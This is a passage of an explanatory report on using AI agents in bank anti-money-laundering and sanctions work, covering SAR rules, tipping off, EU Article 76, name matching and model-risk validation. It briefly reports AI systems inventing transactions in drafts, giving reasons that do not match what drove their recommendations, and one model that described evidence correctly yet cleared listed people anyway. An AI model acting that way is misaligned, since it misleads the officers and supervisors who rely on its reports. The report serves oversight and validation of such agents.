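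An agent could usefully track these dates, but letting it release the payment is riskier, because miscounting a bank holiday could involve the bank in laundering. The nominated officer can also go to prison for up to five years for knowingly letting staff proceed without consent.

### Ending the relationship, and Article 76 of the EU regulation

After a report, the bank may have to decide whether to keep the customer. Under the US FFIEC manual, banks should have procedures for when to refer repeated reports to senior management and lawyers, and when to close the account. Law enforcement sometimes asks a bank to keep an account open so that investigators can trace the money, but the manual leaves the final decision to the bank. UK banks also make this decision themselves, subject to the consent process if the closing balance may be criminal property.

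The EU's new AML rulebook, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), includes a specific rule on human involvement at this step. The rulebook applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws that implement an earlier directive.

*Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) lets banks make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems, if the data come from the regulation's customer due-diligence process. Three kinds of decision also need "meaningful human intervention" to make sure that they are accurate and appropriate:

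- entering into, refusing or maintaining a business relationship with a customer;
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing relationship;
- increasing or reducing the due-diligence measures that the bank applies to a customer.

Closing an account fits best under the first item on the list, as a refusal to maintain the relationship. The list doesn't include reporting a suspicion or closing an alert. The customer can obtain an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a suspicion report. The regulation separately makes a compliance officer responsible for sending reports to the financial intelligence unit, so a bank couldn't leave reporting to an agent with nobody in charge.

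The list still affects everyday alert work. Suppose an agent at a Dutch bank closes an alert about a shop and also lowers the shop's risk rating, so that the bank checks its documents less often. Article 76 requires a person to intervene in the decision to reduce the checks, but not in the decision to close the alert. A bank that automated both as one step would break the rule, even though it hadn't refused the shop any service.

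### Tipping off

Tipping off means letting someone learn about a suspicion report or a related investigation. UK bank staff who do this commit a crime if the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation, and the maximum sentence is two years. The US rule forbids a bank and its staff from disclosing a suspicious activity report (SAR) or any information that would reveal that one exists.

Banks often respond by barring agents from contacting customers about an alert, as in the example from Hsu and colleagues, but the law is not quite that strict. The US agencies' *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (FinCEN, September 2026) clarified what banks can discuss. A bank may ask the shop owner where his cash came from, or tell him that it is closing his account because of suspected fraud. It may discuss the dates and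 amounts of his deposits, even if a knowledgeable customer could guess from them that a SAR exists.

So the question itself is lawful, but an agent might add something that reveals the report. An agent that has read the case file has to keep the report out of every reply, however the customer asks about it. Even a truthful "no" to "have you reported me?" would disclose confidential information, because FFIEC also treats the non-existence of a SAR as confidential. If the agent told every unreported customer that it hadn't reported them, its refusal to answer the others would reveal that they had been reported. A customer can also ask an agent the same question many times in slightly different words, which would quickly make a human investigator suspicious.

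A bank that needs information can have a trained person ask for it, or use ordinary software with no access to the case file to send a standard request for documents. Either is much safer than an open-ended conversation with the agent that drafted the report.

### How well agents investigate and draft

Drafting SARs is an obvious job for an agent, since the final stages of preparing one take between 25 and 315 minutes by FinCEN's estimate. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first gave raw case data to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The models wrote coherent drafts for simple cases, but in cases with several suspects and long transaction histories they invented interactions and transactions. Correcting these errors took up the time that investigators had saved.

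The team then built a system in which one component identifies the likely types of crime, and a planning agent calls on specialist agents to look for patterns such as unusual locations or sudden bursts of payments. Another agent drafts the narrative, and a separate one checks it against the data before an investigator edits it. The system masks sensitive details before they reach an outside language model.

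Six experienced investigators from a global fintech company rated the drafts on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues converted these to 70% and 61%, and described the second figure as a time saving of around 61%, but it is only 3.06 divided by 5. By the same method, the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% saving. The investigators' ratings were close to the middle of the scale. The paper doesn't report how many drafts they rated or how long comparable drafts took without the system, and it doesn't make clear whether the drafts came from real cases.

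In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), a language model handled the earlier step of sorting alerts, recommending whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each one. The model had to cite evidence for its main claims and list any contradictory or missing evidence. The system then changed a key fact, such as by removing a link to a high-risk business partner, to see whether the recommendation and its reasons changed sensibly.

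The alerts were synthetic, so the right answers came from the simulation, not investigators. The system scored 0.62 for escalation on F1, a measure that combines the share of its escalations that were correct with the share of alerts needing escalation that it caught. If those two rates were equal, it missed 38% of the alerts it should have escalated. This was the best overall result among the methods in the study, which included rules and older machine-learning models, but a bank could hardly let such a system close alerts by itself.

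Its explanations scored 0.98 for citation validity but only 0.88 for evidence support. An officer who finds that a cited document is genuine may assume that it supports the claim, but sometimes it won't. The explanations scored 0.76 on the test that changed key facts, so the stated reasons didn't always match what drove the recommendation.

Real cases are easier to obtain in cryptocurrency because many transactions are public. *AMLBench* (2026) uses real blockchain incidents and gives an agent the initial clues and a time window. The agent searches for transactions, reads the results and decides where to look next until it submits its findings. The benchmark gives each language model the same instructions and tools so that the comparison is fair. It tests how well an agent follows money, which is only part of a bank investigator's work. In the shop owner's case, for example, the investigator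 needs to know why he split the cash more than where it went.

Agents can also search the news for signs that a customer has been involved in crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes an open-source system that searches the web and produces a risk score and a verdict. An EU bank that used such a score to refuse a customer would need to show that the articles count as due-diligence data under Article 76, and have a person check that the articles are about the right customer.

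Sardine, which sells fraud and compliance software, including AI agents, has published a framework for overseeing agents in financial services. A bank may find it a useful starting point for its own procedures, but Sardine has a commercial interest in promoting agents, and the framework is not evidence that Sardine's agents work well.

### Who answers for a missed report

US authorities can penalise individual officers as well as banks. Michael LaFontaine was chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, which capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could produce and still had too few staff to review them. Subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine about the caps. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty against the bank in 2018 and fined LaFontaine $450,000 in 2020. FFIEC warns that banks shouldn't tailor the volume of alerts solely to their staffing, and examiners now check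 for this under its examination manual.

An agent that could read every alert would remove the main reason for a cap on alerts, but it could also bring the cap back in a less visible form. If a bank's investigators can handle 100 cases a day, and a manager adjusts the agent until it escalates about 100, staffing again determines what the bank investigates, even though the bank's records would show that it had reviewed every alert.

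Such records are only as reliable as the reviews behind them. In March 2026 FinCEN penalised the broker-dealer Canaccord Genuity, whose staff had given examiners hundreds of records of alert reviews that never took place. The firm failed to file at least 160 SARs, according to Mondaq. Unlike those staff, an officer who approves an agent's closures without reading them may not intend to deceive anyone, but a supervisor who later relies on the approvals would be misled in much the same way.

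Manual monitoring can also fail. UBS Financial Services, another broker-dealer, at first monitored foreign-currency wires through a quarterly report that staff generated by hand. Between January 2019 and June 2023, it reviewed thousands of wires inadequately or left them out of monitoring, as Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case* reports. An agent that checked each wire on the day it arrived might well have done better.

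The penalties in all these US cases were for system-wide failures. Examiners generally shouldn't criticise a bank over one missed SAR if it has a sound process and followed it, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. For a US compliance officer, approving an agent's settings may therefore carry more personal risk than approving any single closure. A UK nominated officer faces both risks, because failing to report even one case despite reasonable grounds for suspicion can lead to up to five years in prison.

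## When must a person decide on a sanctions match?

No US, UK or EU law requires a human to judge whether a screening hit is a true match, although from July 2027 EU law will require a person to be involved in some related decisions about customers. If a bank sends money to a sanctioned person, US and UK authorities can fine it even if it took reasonable care and did not know who the person was. By contrast, a bank that misses one suspicious customer can often defend itself by showing that its process was sound.

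### Why most hits are false

Sanctions screening is mostly a search for names. Software compares a bank's customers, and the parties to each payment, with official lists of sanctioned people, companies and ships. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the main US list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). The UK and the EU have their own lists, and a person may be on one list but not another.

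An exact search would miss too many people, because a Russian or Arabic name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Banks therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are, often from 0 to 100. One common method counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. Another ignores the order of the words. A score above the bank's threshold produces a hit. A lower threshold catches more misspellings but also flags more people who aren't on the sanctions list. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, a public search tool, lets users set the threshold with a slider, but OFAC doesn't recommend a setting.

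Most hits are false because very few customers are on a sanctions list. Suppose a bank screens 500,000 customers, of whom five are listed, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the others. The bank gets about 5,000 false hits and at most five true ones.

Even an identical name is weak evidence of a match. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. A rule-based matcher scored the pair at 0.98 out of 1, but the men have different fathers and national ID numbers. Some older list entries lack such details, and the U.S. Treasury has been adding birth dates, nationalities and other identifiers to make screening easier.

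### One hit, from the name to the shareholders

Suppose that the furniture importer sending €40,000 to a supplier has an American bank. The screening software has held the payment because of the supplier's director, and the agent sets out the two identities:

| | Supplier's director | Person on the SDN List |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Andrei Morozenko | Andrey Morozenko |
| Date of birth | 4 March 1971 | 3 April 1971 |
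| Nationality | Cypriot | Russian |
| Address | Limassol | Moscow |

Three of the four details differ, so an agent that only counted them would recommend release. But the two dates would match if someone had swapped the day and month in one of them. A Russian can also acquire Cypriot nationality and move to Limassol. The sanctions officer should probably ask for a copy of the director's passport before deciding.

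OFAC rewrote its guidance on judging matches in September 2026. Under *OFAC FAQ 5*, a bank should compare everything in the list entry with everything it knows about the party, and ask for documents if necessary. A different birth date or nationality counts against a match, but OFAC doesn't specify how many differences are enough to clear someone. An agent can easily retrieve the details and point out a discrepancy such as a swapped date. Deciding which differences have an innocent explanation and when to stop looking takes judgement.

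If the passport shows that the director is the listed man, the officer still has to find out who owns the supplier, because the supplier is receiving the payment. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own at least 50% of it, even if the company isn't on any list. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) requires banks to add blocked persons' stakes together. If the director owns 30% and another blocked person owns 20%, the supplier is blocked. If he owns 30% and no other blocked person has a stake, the supplier isn't blocked, but the bank must still check that it isn't dealing with him indirectly through the company.

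Indirect ownership is easy to get wrong. Suppose the director owns half of a holding company, which owns half of the supplier. The holding company is blocked, so its whole 50% stake counts and the supplier is blocked too. An agent might instead multiply the two shares and report a stake of 25%. Ordinary software can do this calculation reliably once somebody has identified the shareholders.

That last step can be difficult because sanctioned people sometimes give up ownership only on paper. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) lists warning signs, including transfers to relatives, transfers around the time of the listing, and prices that make no commercial sense. The Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin, for example, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations, each benefiting one of his children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations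 and stopped their money from moving through US banks before sanctioning them.

The importer's bank might find that the director sold his wife a 35% stake three weeks before OFAC listed him, leaving him with 25%. An agent can find the sale and list the warning signs, but no combination of them is decisive, and OFAC wants banks to consider all the circumstances. The law firm Davis Polk objects that this weakens a once-clear ownership test. Wealthy people also put assets in relatives' names for ordinary reasons, and the guidance has no example of a bank resolving a warning sign in the customer's favour. An officer would be wise to consult a lawyer in this case.

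UK and EU asset freezes can also apply to a company that a listed person controls, even if that person owns well under half of it. A British bank might therefore have to freeze a payment that the 50 percent rule alone would not block.

### Clear, reject, block or seek a licence

The US bank has four possible outcomes:

| Disposition | When it applies | What happens to the money | What the bank does next |
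|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The match is false, or a licence or exemption covers the payment | It goes to the supplier | Keeps a record of the review |
| Reject | Sanctions prohibit the payment, but no blocked person has an interest in it | The bank refuses to process it | Reports to OFAC within 10 business days |
| Block | A blocked person has an interest in the payment | It goes into a separate, interest-bearing account | Reports within 10 business days, and again each year while it holds the money |
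| Seek a licence | Someone wants permission for a prohibited payment | It stays where it is | Waits for OFAC's decision |

A bank commits a violation if it rejects a payment it should have blocked. If the supplier is blocked, the bank can't return the €40,000 to the importer, who may still owe the supplier for the furniture. The importer can't avoid this by cancelling the payment. According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a bank that receives an instruction to pay a blocked person should block the funds. If a customer only asks whether such a payment would be legal, there is nothing to block, so an agent that reads customer messages has to distinguish questions from instructions.

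General licences cover anyone who meets their conditions, without an application. An agent can search for one that might fit, but the conditions can be narrow, and misreading them has the same consequences as wrongly clearing a match.

The deadline for reporting to OFAC is simpler than the one for suspicious activity reports. According to OFAC's *If I reject a transaction or block property*, the 10 business days run from the date the bank rejects the transaction or blocks the property, regardless of when an agent finished its memo. According to OFAC's *Reminder to file the 2026 Annual Report of Blocked Property* (2026), a bank that still held blocked property on 30 June also had to file an annual report by 30 September.

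The bank can't wait 10 days to block the money, though. The screening software holds the payment while the agent and officer work, and an approval gate can stop the agent from releasing it without approval.

### Liability without fault, and without a required reviewer

OFAC can impose a civil penalty without proving that a bank knew, or should have known, that it was dealing with a sanctioned person. It does consider the quality of the bank's compliance programme when it sets the amount. The maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute is twice the value of the transaction or a set sum adjusted for inflation, whichever is larger. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

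OFAC's rules are much less strict about how a bank avoids violations. OFAC says US firms "may choose" to screen names as part of a programme based on their risks, though bank examiners would object if a bank didn't screen at all. The rules don't require that a human, rather than software, clear a hit or block a payment.

OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) is the closest OFAC comes to requiring that a person decide. It says that software flags some innocent transactions and that "this is where human intervention becomes critical". This is advice, and it was written for name-matching software that could do no research of its own. The 2026 guidance suggests referring uncertain hits to a supervisor or the compliance department. A bank may proceed if it "can reasonably determine the match is not valid", but the guidance doesn't specify that a person must make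 that determination.

The older answer also recommends that banks talk to OFAC before blocking most payments. Mr. Sanctions' *September 9, 2026* (2026), a specialist blog post, doesn't list it among the answers OFAC amended that day. But under the new guidance OFAC no longer confirms whether a match is true, so a bank that can't decide has to rely on its own officers and lawyers, and on its records of what they checked.

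As in the US, no UK rule requires a person to review a sanctions match. A bank that knows or reasonably suspects that a customer is on the UK list must freeze the customer's money and, as soon as practicable, tell the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the UK Treasury. Since June 2022, OFSI has not had to prove fault in civil cases. Before then, it had to show that a firm knew or had reasonable cause to suspect that it was breaching sanctions, and prosecutors must still show this in criminal cases.

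EU regulations are directly binding, but national authorities enforce them. Under the main regulation on Russian asset freezes, a bank isn't liable if it didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching the freeze. As with suspicious activity reports, an agent's memo could be evidence that the bank had reasonable cause to suspect a breach, even if nobody read it. The bank must report frozen accounts within two weeks.

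For instant euro payments, by contrast, EU law removes the officer's review. Banks must check their customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and may not also screen each instant payment against those lists. The transfer must arrive within 10 seconds, which leaves no time for an officer to review a match.

Article 76 of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is the partial exception. It will require meaningful human intervention when AI helps a bank refuse a customer or change the due-diligence checks it applies. Under that regulation, due diligence includes sanctions checks on customers. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, asks whether clearing a hit could also count as such a decision. If it does, an agent that sends fewer hits to humans will reduce human involvement in decisions where the regulation requires it.

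### How well language models judge matches

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), by two Federal Reserve Board staff members, compares language models with fuzzy matching. Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each with an identical version, an unrelated one, a variation that should match and a similar one that shouldn't, making 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o helped write the close variations. Four larger language models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Mistral Large, scored each pair from 0 to 100.

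On average, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more of the true matches. Four smaller models detected just as many and cut false positives by 80%. Speed was the main drawback. A large model took nearly half a second per comparison, while the fuzzy methods made 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore used fuzzy matching for the obvious pairs and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model, which cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

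These figures are promising, but the test was easier than real screening in some ways. It included no personal names. The names and addresses came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, but the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Half of the pairs were true matches, whereas almost all of a bank's hits are false.

Some of the answers the test counts as correct are also debatable. It treats "Havin Bank Limited" and "Haven Banking Co." as different organisations, so a model scores higher for telling them apart. A sanctions officer would first want to know whether one name was a misspelling of the other.

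Smith and colleagues used harder data, consisting of 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and other public sources. Analysts at OpenSanctions, a database that combines such lists, had judged most of the pairs by hand. The best language model had an F1 score of 99.0%, against 91.3% for a rule-based matcher. But F1 gives equal weight to false matches and missed ones, while a bank cares far more about the missed ones. The rule-based matcher caught 99.4% of the true matches. A smaller open model with an optimised prompt had an F1 score of 98.2% but caught only 97.9% of the true matches, so it missed more than three times as many. With a simpler prompt, the same model caught 99.3% but produced more false matches. A bank that chooses a model by F1 score alone could therefore pick a setting that misses more true matches.

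OpenSanctions has begun to use language models to find duplicate entries across lists. One model decides whether two entries match, and a second looks for reasons to distrust that decision. If they disagree, the pair goes back to a person, according to OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). If both models make the same mistake, the pair isn't sent to a person.

Huyut's study, from November 2026, comes closest to what an agent would do in a bank. It tested three open models on clearing hits under a written policy, using 12,200 invented customers and the UK and EU lists. The policy allowed the models to clear a customer whose birth date clearly conflicted with the list entry, but a swapped day and month didn't count as a conflict. A simple rule that applied only the date test sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator. The models sent fewer, between 0.6 and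 16.9 per 1,000, mainly because they could recognise a different surname.

The models also cleared some listed people. At first the rule seemed to miss nearly as many, so the models passed the study's safety test. Huyut then found that 21 of the invented customers had the wrong kind of birth date. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody. The models missed between 17 and 24 of 1,097 listed people, and none of the models passed the test.

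One model treated swapped dates and other small differences as conflicts, the same mistake that would release the payment to Morozenko's company. Another mostly failed on names, treating typing errors or a changed word order as signs of a different person. The third usually described the evidence correctly but then cleared the customer anyway, so an officer who read its reasons would find nothing wrong with them. The models were of moderate size and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may well do better. For now, it seems sound to follow Huyut's advice to leave dates to ordinary software and have people check a sample of the hits that a model clears.

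The largest gap was in the name search, which runs before the models. Fuzzy matching found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. The other 31% produced no hit, so neither an agent nor an officer could have stopped them. A second search method raised the share found to 74%.

### What failed at Bank of Scotland

Automated screening at Bank of Scotland, part of Lloyds Banking Group, also missed a match because of a spelling difference. On 6 February 2023, Dmitrii Ovsiannikov, a former governor of Russian-occupied Sevastopol, opened an account with the bank's Halifax brand. His UK passport spelled his name differently from the UK sanctions list and omitted his middle name, as MPA's *Russian sanctions breach costs Bank of Scotland £160,000* reports. Over the next few weeks, the bank processed 24 payments to or from the account, worth £77,383.39 in total, according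 to BCLP's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence*.

The bank had a second chance to catch him when a commercial database flagged him as a politically exposed person (PEP), meaning someone whose public position creates a higher risk of corruption. The employee who reviewed the alert wrongly concluded that the UK had taken him off its sanctions list. Only the EU had done so, as Greenberg Traurig's *UK's OFSI Imposes Penalty on Bank of Scotland for Russia Sanctions Violations* explains. The bank's procedures also lacked an explicit instruction to send every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team.

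The screen, the reviewer and the escalation procedure all failed. An agent working on the PEP alert could have checked the current UK list in seconds and might have prevented most of the payments. But if it had relied on the same commercial data as the employee, it could have made the same mistake and written a more convincing memo to support it. A rule that sent every such alert to the sanctions team would have helped in either case.

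OFSI halved the bank's fine to £160,000 because the bank had reported the breach itself. OFSI's newer guidance caps the discount for reporting a breach and cooperating at 30%. In a blog post on the case, *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), OFSI advises firms to check that their screening can handle different spellings and that staff know whom to contact about a possible match.

In the largest recent US case of this kind, GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch from 2018 to 2021 through his nephew. GVA's staff knew the nephew was the oligarch's proxy, so a better name search would have made no difference. OFAC fined the firm about $216 million in June 2025, partly for failing to comply with a subpoena.

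## How can model-risk management cover an agent that decides nothing?

Model-risk management has never been limited to models with authority to decide. Banks validate credit scores because people and systems rely on them, even though a score doesn't lend money. An agent that ranks money-laundering alerts and drafts memos can be validated in much the same way, although its output is mostly text and is harder to test. Supervisors differ on whether it has to be. Singapore's new guidelines include agents, the UK's expectations for larger banks are probably broad enough to cover them, and the US agencies have left them out.

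### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the original US model-risk guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be someone's judgment, as long as the output was a number.

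SR 11-7 defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. A model may contain an error, or a bank may use a sound model for the wrong job, such as scoring a bakery with a model built on car loans. The second mistake is especially easy to make with an agent, because it will produce a fluent memo on almost any case.

The main safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on an early launch, and no influence if managers can ignore their objections.

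Validation under SR 11-7 had three elements. Validators examined whether the model's design suited its purpose (conceptual soundness). The bank kept checking that the model worked as intended as conditions changed (ongoing monitoring) and compared its outputs with what happened (outcomes analysis). Banks were to review each model at least once a year, though in October 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate annually.

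### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. Under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a model must now be a "complex" quantitative method. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI from it because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

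The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC says that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

The agencies also rescinded their 2021 statement on how MRM applied to anti-money-laundering systems, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Credit scores still fit the new definition of a model, but much of the technology in AML work may not. In the case of the shop owner who deposited $9,500 four times, a fixed rule raised the alert and an agent triaged it. The rule is probably too simple to count as a model, and the guidance explicitly excludes agents. If the bank also uses a statistical model to rate customers' risk, the guidance covers that model, which is the easiest of the three to validate by traditional methods.

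In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a US trade body, asked the federal government to clarify how model-risk guidance applied to AI. The agencies instead promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model-risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. It isn't clear whether they have published it. Even if they have, a request for information only gathers comments, so US guidance on agents is probably some way off.

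Banks still need controls on agents that fall outside the scope of SR 26-2. Their own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on tools the guidance doesn't cover, according to a footnote in it quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the company Roval AI. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the agencies excluded agents because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that existing risk-management expectations still apply. An examiner can still criticise a bank for missing suspicious activity because nobody tested its agent properly, even if the examiner can't criticise it for departing from SR 26-2.

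Customers and investors can also sue. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The percentage isn't specific to banks, and it probably reflects a very low starting point.

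### The UK, Singapore and the FSB

| Framework | Does it cover agents? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | No | Guidance without enforceable standards |
| UK: SS1/23 | Probably, for the banks it applies to | Supervisory expectations, in effect since May 2024 |
| Singapore: AI risk-management guidelines | Yes | Final; take effect in stages from October 2027 |
| International: FSB sound practices | Yes | Final; voluntary |

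The UK's SS1/23 is a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its definition of a model resembles the American one from 2011, but it also allows qualitative output. A language model is a statistical system that turns input data into text, so an agent that writes memos fits this definition reasonably well. Under SS1/23, banks should keep an inventory of their models, tier them by materiality and complexity, have them validated independently, and make a senior manager accountable for the whole framework. But the statement applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, and many smaller banks don't have that permission.

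The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk-management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*). MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

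Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a legal guide, summarises the three measures of materiality proposed in the draft guidelines. Impact is the potential consequence if the AI fails, complexity comes from the technology or the data, and reliance depends on how much humans are involved. Reliance is worth measuring, but a bank could easily understate it. If the bank assumes that an alert-triage agent is low-reliance because an analyst signs every closure, the agent may get light controls even though the analyst rarely disagrees with it. It would be safer to base the rating on how often analysts examine the evidence and reach a different conclusion.

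The FSB's sound practices cover testing and performance monitoring in Sound Practice 9 and human oversight in Sound Practice 10. The June consultation text ties the right kind of oversight to how material, explainable, risky, complex and autonomous each use is. A bank that follows both practices can't treat an officer's review as a reason to skip testing, or good test results as a reason to skip the review. The law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they aren't binding, and its *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises institutions to keep a central inventory of their AI.

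### Taking one triage agent through the life cycle

Suppose a US bank wants to apply model-risk management voluntarily to an agent that triages structuring alerts on retail accounts. The agent ranks 4,000 alerts a month, drafts a memo on each and recommends whether to close or escalate it. An analyst makes the decision.

The inventory entry should describe the whole deployment, not just the product. It should name the supplier and record which alerts the agent may work on and who decides them. If another team wants to use the agent for sanctions hits, that use is a new deployment and needs its own entry, even if the code stays the same.

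The bank then assigns the deployment to a tier, which determines how much testing it gets. Useful criteria for choosing the tier are autonomy, reversibility and reach. This agent has little formal autonomy, but its mistakes are harder to reverse than they look, because the bank can reopen a closed alert but usually has no reason to. Its reach is also wide, since one fault could affect thousands of alerts. A cautious bank would therefore put it in a high tier, while an agent that only renames uploaded documents could go in a low one.

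Validation begins with the design. In the shop owner's case, the most important evidence might be the teller's note about the $10,000 form. If the agent has no access to tellers' notes, a better language model won't help, and validators can find that gap before they run any tests.

Outcomes analysis is harder. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted, but a bank seldom learns whether a customer was laundering money. A SAR records only a suspicion. Validators can compare the agent's recommendations with investigators' decisions on old alerts, preferably decisions made without seeing an agent's memo. Some of those decisions will have been wrong, so the bank also needs constructed cases with known answers.

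Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. If 95% of alerts are harmless, an agent that recommends closing all of them is 95% accurate but misses every alert that needs escalation. The bank should instead count how many of those alerts the agent misses. How much a perfect result shows depends on the number of cases tested. If the agent misses none of 300 alerts that needed escalation, the bank can be about 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 1%, because an agent that missed 1% would have only a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. If it misses none of 30, the bank can only rule out miss rates above roughly 10% with the same confidence. Both figures assume that the test alerts resemble the ones the agent will see in use.

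Validators should run each case several times, since an agent may take different steps on each run. They should also check the memos against the original records and look for important facts the memos leave out. A second language model can do some of this checking cheaply, but if it comes from the same supplier as the first, it may well make the same mistakes.

Once the agent is running, the bank needs to know when its behaviour changes. If the share of alerts it recommends escalating falls from 5% to 3%, the agent may have become worse, or customers may have made fewer suspicious deposits. The bank can tell which by giving the agent the same 200 test cases every week. If its answers change, the cause is in the deployment. If they don't, the bank should look at the new alerts and a sample of closed ones. How often analysts overrule the agent is also worth tracking, but a fall could mean either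 that the agent has improved or that analysts have stopped checking its work.

SR 11-7 expected banks to validate material changes to a model, and an agent can change in more ways than a credit score can. Han's credit experiment, in which a routine refresh turned a refusal into an approval, involved a much simpler system. The bank might agree in advance on triggers like these:

| Change | What the bank does before relying on the agent again |
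|---|---|
| The supplier updates the language model | Repeats the full set of tests |
| Staff edit the agent's instructions | Repeats the tests on escalation and on omitted facts |
| The agent gets a new tool or data source | Tests whether it uses the source correctly, and checks its access rights |
| The monitoring system starts raising a new kind of alert | Keeps those alerts away from the agent until validators have tested it on them |
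| The agent gets permission to close alerts | Assigns a new tier and treats it as a new deployment |

The supplier's updates are the hardest to control. The bank's contract should let it stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. The bank should also have enough trained analysts to work alerts by hand if it has to switch the agent off.

### A formula for expected harm

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the balance they would lose in a default, and the amount outstanding. If a bakery that owes $150,000 has a 2% chance of defaulting and the bank would lose 40% of the balance, the expected loss is $1,200.

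Two Federal Reserve economists have adapted this formula to agents. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives their own views, define expected harm as

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius,

where the blast radius, or reach, is how far the harm spreads. They had in mind agents that take consequential actions. For an agent that only advises, a bank can count a bad recommendation as the harmful action and let the reach depend on how many of those recommendations its analysts accept.

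Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the triage agent develops a fault and recommends closing 100 alerts a week that deserve escalation. Each wrongly closed alert costs the bank $3,000 on average, for a new investigation, a late report and a share of any penalty. These numbers are invented.

| How the bank works | Alerts wrongly closed | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts overrule 75% of the bad recommendations, and the bank fixes the fault after one week | 25 | $1,500 |
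| Analysts overrule 75%, and the bank fixes it after four weeks | 100 | $6,000 |
| Analysts accept every recommendation, and the bank fixes it after four weeks | 400 | $24,000 |
| The agent closes alerts itself, and the bank fixes it after four weeks | 400 | $24,000 |

The last two rows are the same, so on this measure, taking away the agent's authority to close alerts makes no difference if analysts accept everything it recommends. Quick detection helps a lot, at least while the bank can still undo the harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works for irreversible harm.

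The formula is better for comparing controls than for predicting losses. Nobody has good data on how often such faults occur, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative. An average also hides how uneven the losses would be. In the second row, the bank would lose nothing in most months and $300,000 in about one month in fifty.

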